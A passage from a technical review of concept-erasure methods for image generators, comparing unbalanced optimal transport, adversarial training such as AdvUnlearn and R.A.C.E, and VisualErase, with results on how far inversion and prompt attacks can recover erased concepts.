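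A further term, based on unbalanced optimal transport, keeps the output realistic. Standard optimal transport finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, and the result must match the target exactly. The target here is the old generator's output, which contains the forbidden class, so an exact match would bring the class back. Unbalanced optimal transport penalizes a mismatch but allows it, so the generator can drop the class and make more of the others.

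On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method cut the number of forbidden pictures by an average of 85.5 per cent with one type of generator, CTM, and 92.4 per cent with another, MeanFlow. FID for the remaining classes rose from 4.6 to 7.0 with CTM and from 8.0 to 19.5 with MeanFlow. The method removed the most in only three of the six tests, although Choi and colleagues say it does so consistently. Its real advantage is that it removes most of a class without ruining the generator. Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forbidden class, removed 95 per cent of ships from CTM, compared with 85 per cent for the new method, but left the generator with an FID of 209 instead of 5.9.

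The loss may explain some of the remainder. For a code that used to produce a ship, the loss falls almost to zero as the picture moves away from the anchor and gets close to the boundary. Once the picture crosses the boundary, the second case applies and penalises any difference from the old picture, which was a ship. The loss alone can therefore favour stopping just short of the boundary, so the realism term has to move the picture across.

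The margin m also needs careful tuning. In tests on ships, 0.34 worked best, while 0.30 or less left traces of ships and 0.40 or more began to damage neighbouring classes. Defining the region by outputs thus avoids choosing a radius in code space but requires a similar choice in feature space. Choi and colleagues measured removal on random draws and did not search for codes that still produce the class.

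### Training against the worst code

A stricter method would search for the most harmful code at every step and train on that one. In symbols, it would choose the weights θ to minimise

[maximum over permitted z of forget(θ, z)] + λ · [mean over z in R of retain(θ, z)]

where R again holds the codes whose pictures should stay. For starting noise in Stable Diffusion, the permitted codes might be those with a length near 128. No published method appears to do this for starting noise.

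Researchers already train against the worst-case prompt. *R.A.C.E* (2024) searches for a small change to the text embedding that restores the concept, and includes it in training. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training* introduces AdvUnlearn, which replaces the original prompt in the loss with an adversarial one. *AEGIS* (2026) still treats robustness as resistance to such prompts. According to *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), a search based on a few samples fails to cover the concept, while a thorough one takes much more computation. Drawing starting noise at random has the same problem.

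Robustness to adversarial prompts doesn't carry over to latent codes. RECELER trains against such prompts, and Weng and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell's prompts brought back the removed subject in only 14.8 per cent of RECELER's images, compared with 66.7 per cent of ESD's. But inverted latent codes with an empty prompt brought it back about equally often in both models.

Nobody trains this way on starting noise, partly because of the computation required. *R.A.C.E* can attack at a single timestep because the text enters the network at every step. Starting noise enters only once, and its effect is visible only after the whole chain has run. Adaptive Noise Sampling needs 2.2 seconds per image for its scan. At that rate, a 50-step search for each of four codes would take over seven minutes per update, or about 62 hours for 500 updates, not counting the gradients. GANs, VAEs and one-step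 generators take much less computation to search, so they are the natural place to try such training. The gradient search that Moon and colleagues used to test their GAN could serve as the inner loop.

The other reason is that the goal may be unattainable. If some code can always produce a picture of the concept, as the churches generated by the dog model suggest, the maximum never falls to zero, and training against it might keep damaging the generator indefinitely.

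Recent results suggest a less direct route. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, train along the path between noise and picture and don't search for codes at all. They take pictures that show the concept and edit each one to remove it, for example by dressing a naked figure or turning a Van Gogh painting into a realistic photograph. They then add noise to the original and train the network to denoise it into the edited version. If α and σ are the proportions of picture and noise, x is the noisy original and y the compressed edited picture, the network should predict the noise

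ε = (x − α · y) / σ

For example, if a single number has original value 2 and edited value 1, with α = 0.6, σ = 0.8 and added noise of 0.5, its noisy value is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 1.6. The network would normally learn to predict 0.5, and removing that noise would recover the original value, 2. It now learns to predict (1.6 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 1.25, and removing that much noise gives the edited value, 1.

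The network learns this with both the picture's prompt and an empty one. The researchers tested each part on Van Gogh's style with TINA+, their own text-free inversion test.

| Training | Style recovered by TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|
| With prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| With empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, plus a retention loss | 0% | 14.7 |

The original model's FID was 14.0, so the damage was small with the retention loss. Training without a prompt accounts for nearly all the difference, which supports the earlier finding that many methods only cut the link between words and pictures. For example, five kinds of prompt attack on AdvUnlearn recovered Van Gogh's style at most 2 per cent of the time, but TINA+ recovered it 68 per cent of the time. *VisualErase* reduced TINA+'s recovery rate for nudity from 42.4 per cent in the original model to zero, and for pictures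 of Taylor Swift from 100 to 6 per cent.

These results weaken the argument that inversion must always succeed. In principle, a sampler may still have a code for every picture. TINA+ could no longer find it, but a stronger search might. Xiang and colleagues designed both the attack and the defence. The style result comes from 50 cases, so it is still compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 6 per cent.

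The training target also has little effect at the start of generation. It differs from the ordinary target by α / σ times the difference between the original and edited pictures, and this product is close to zero when the input is nearly pure noise. Training therefore mainly changes the later steps, as the picture takes shape, regardless of the starting noise. This could help with freshly sampled noise as well as inverted codes, but the paper reports no test with many seeds per prompt, and Komaei Koma and colleagues report no test with inversion.
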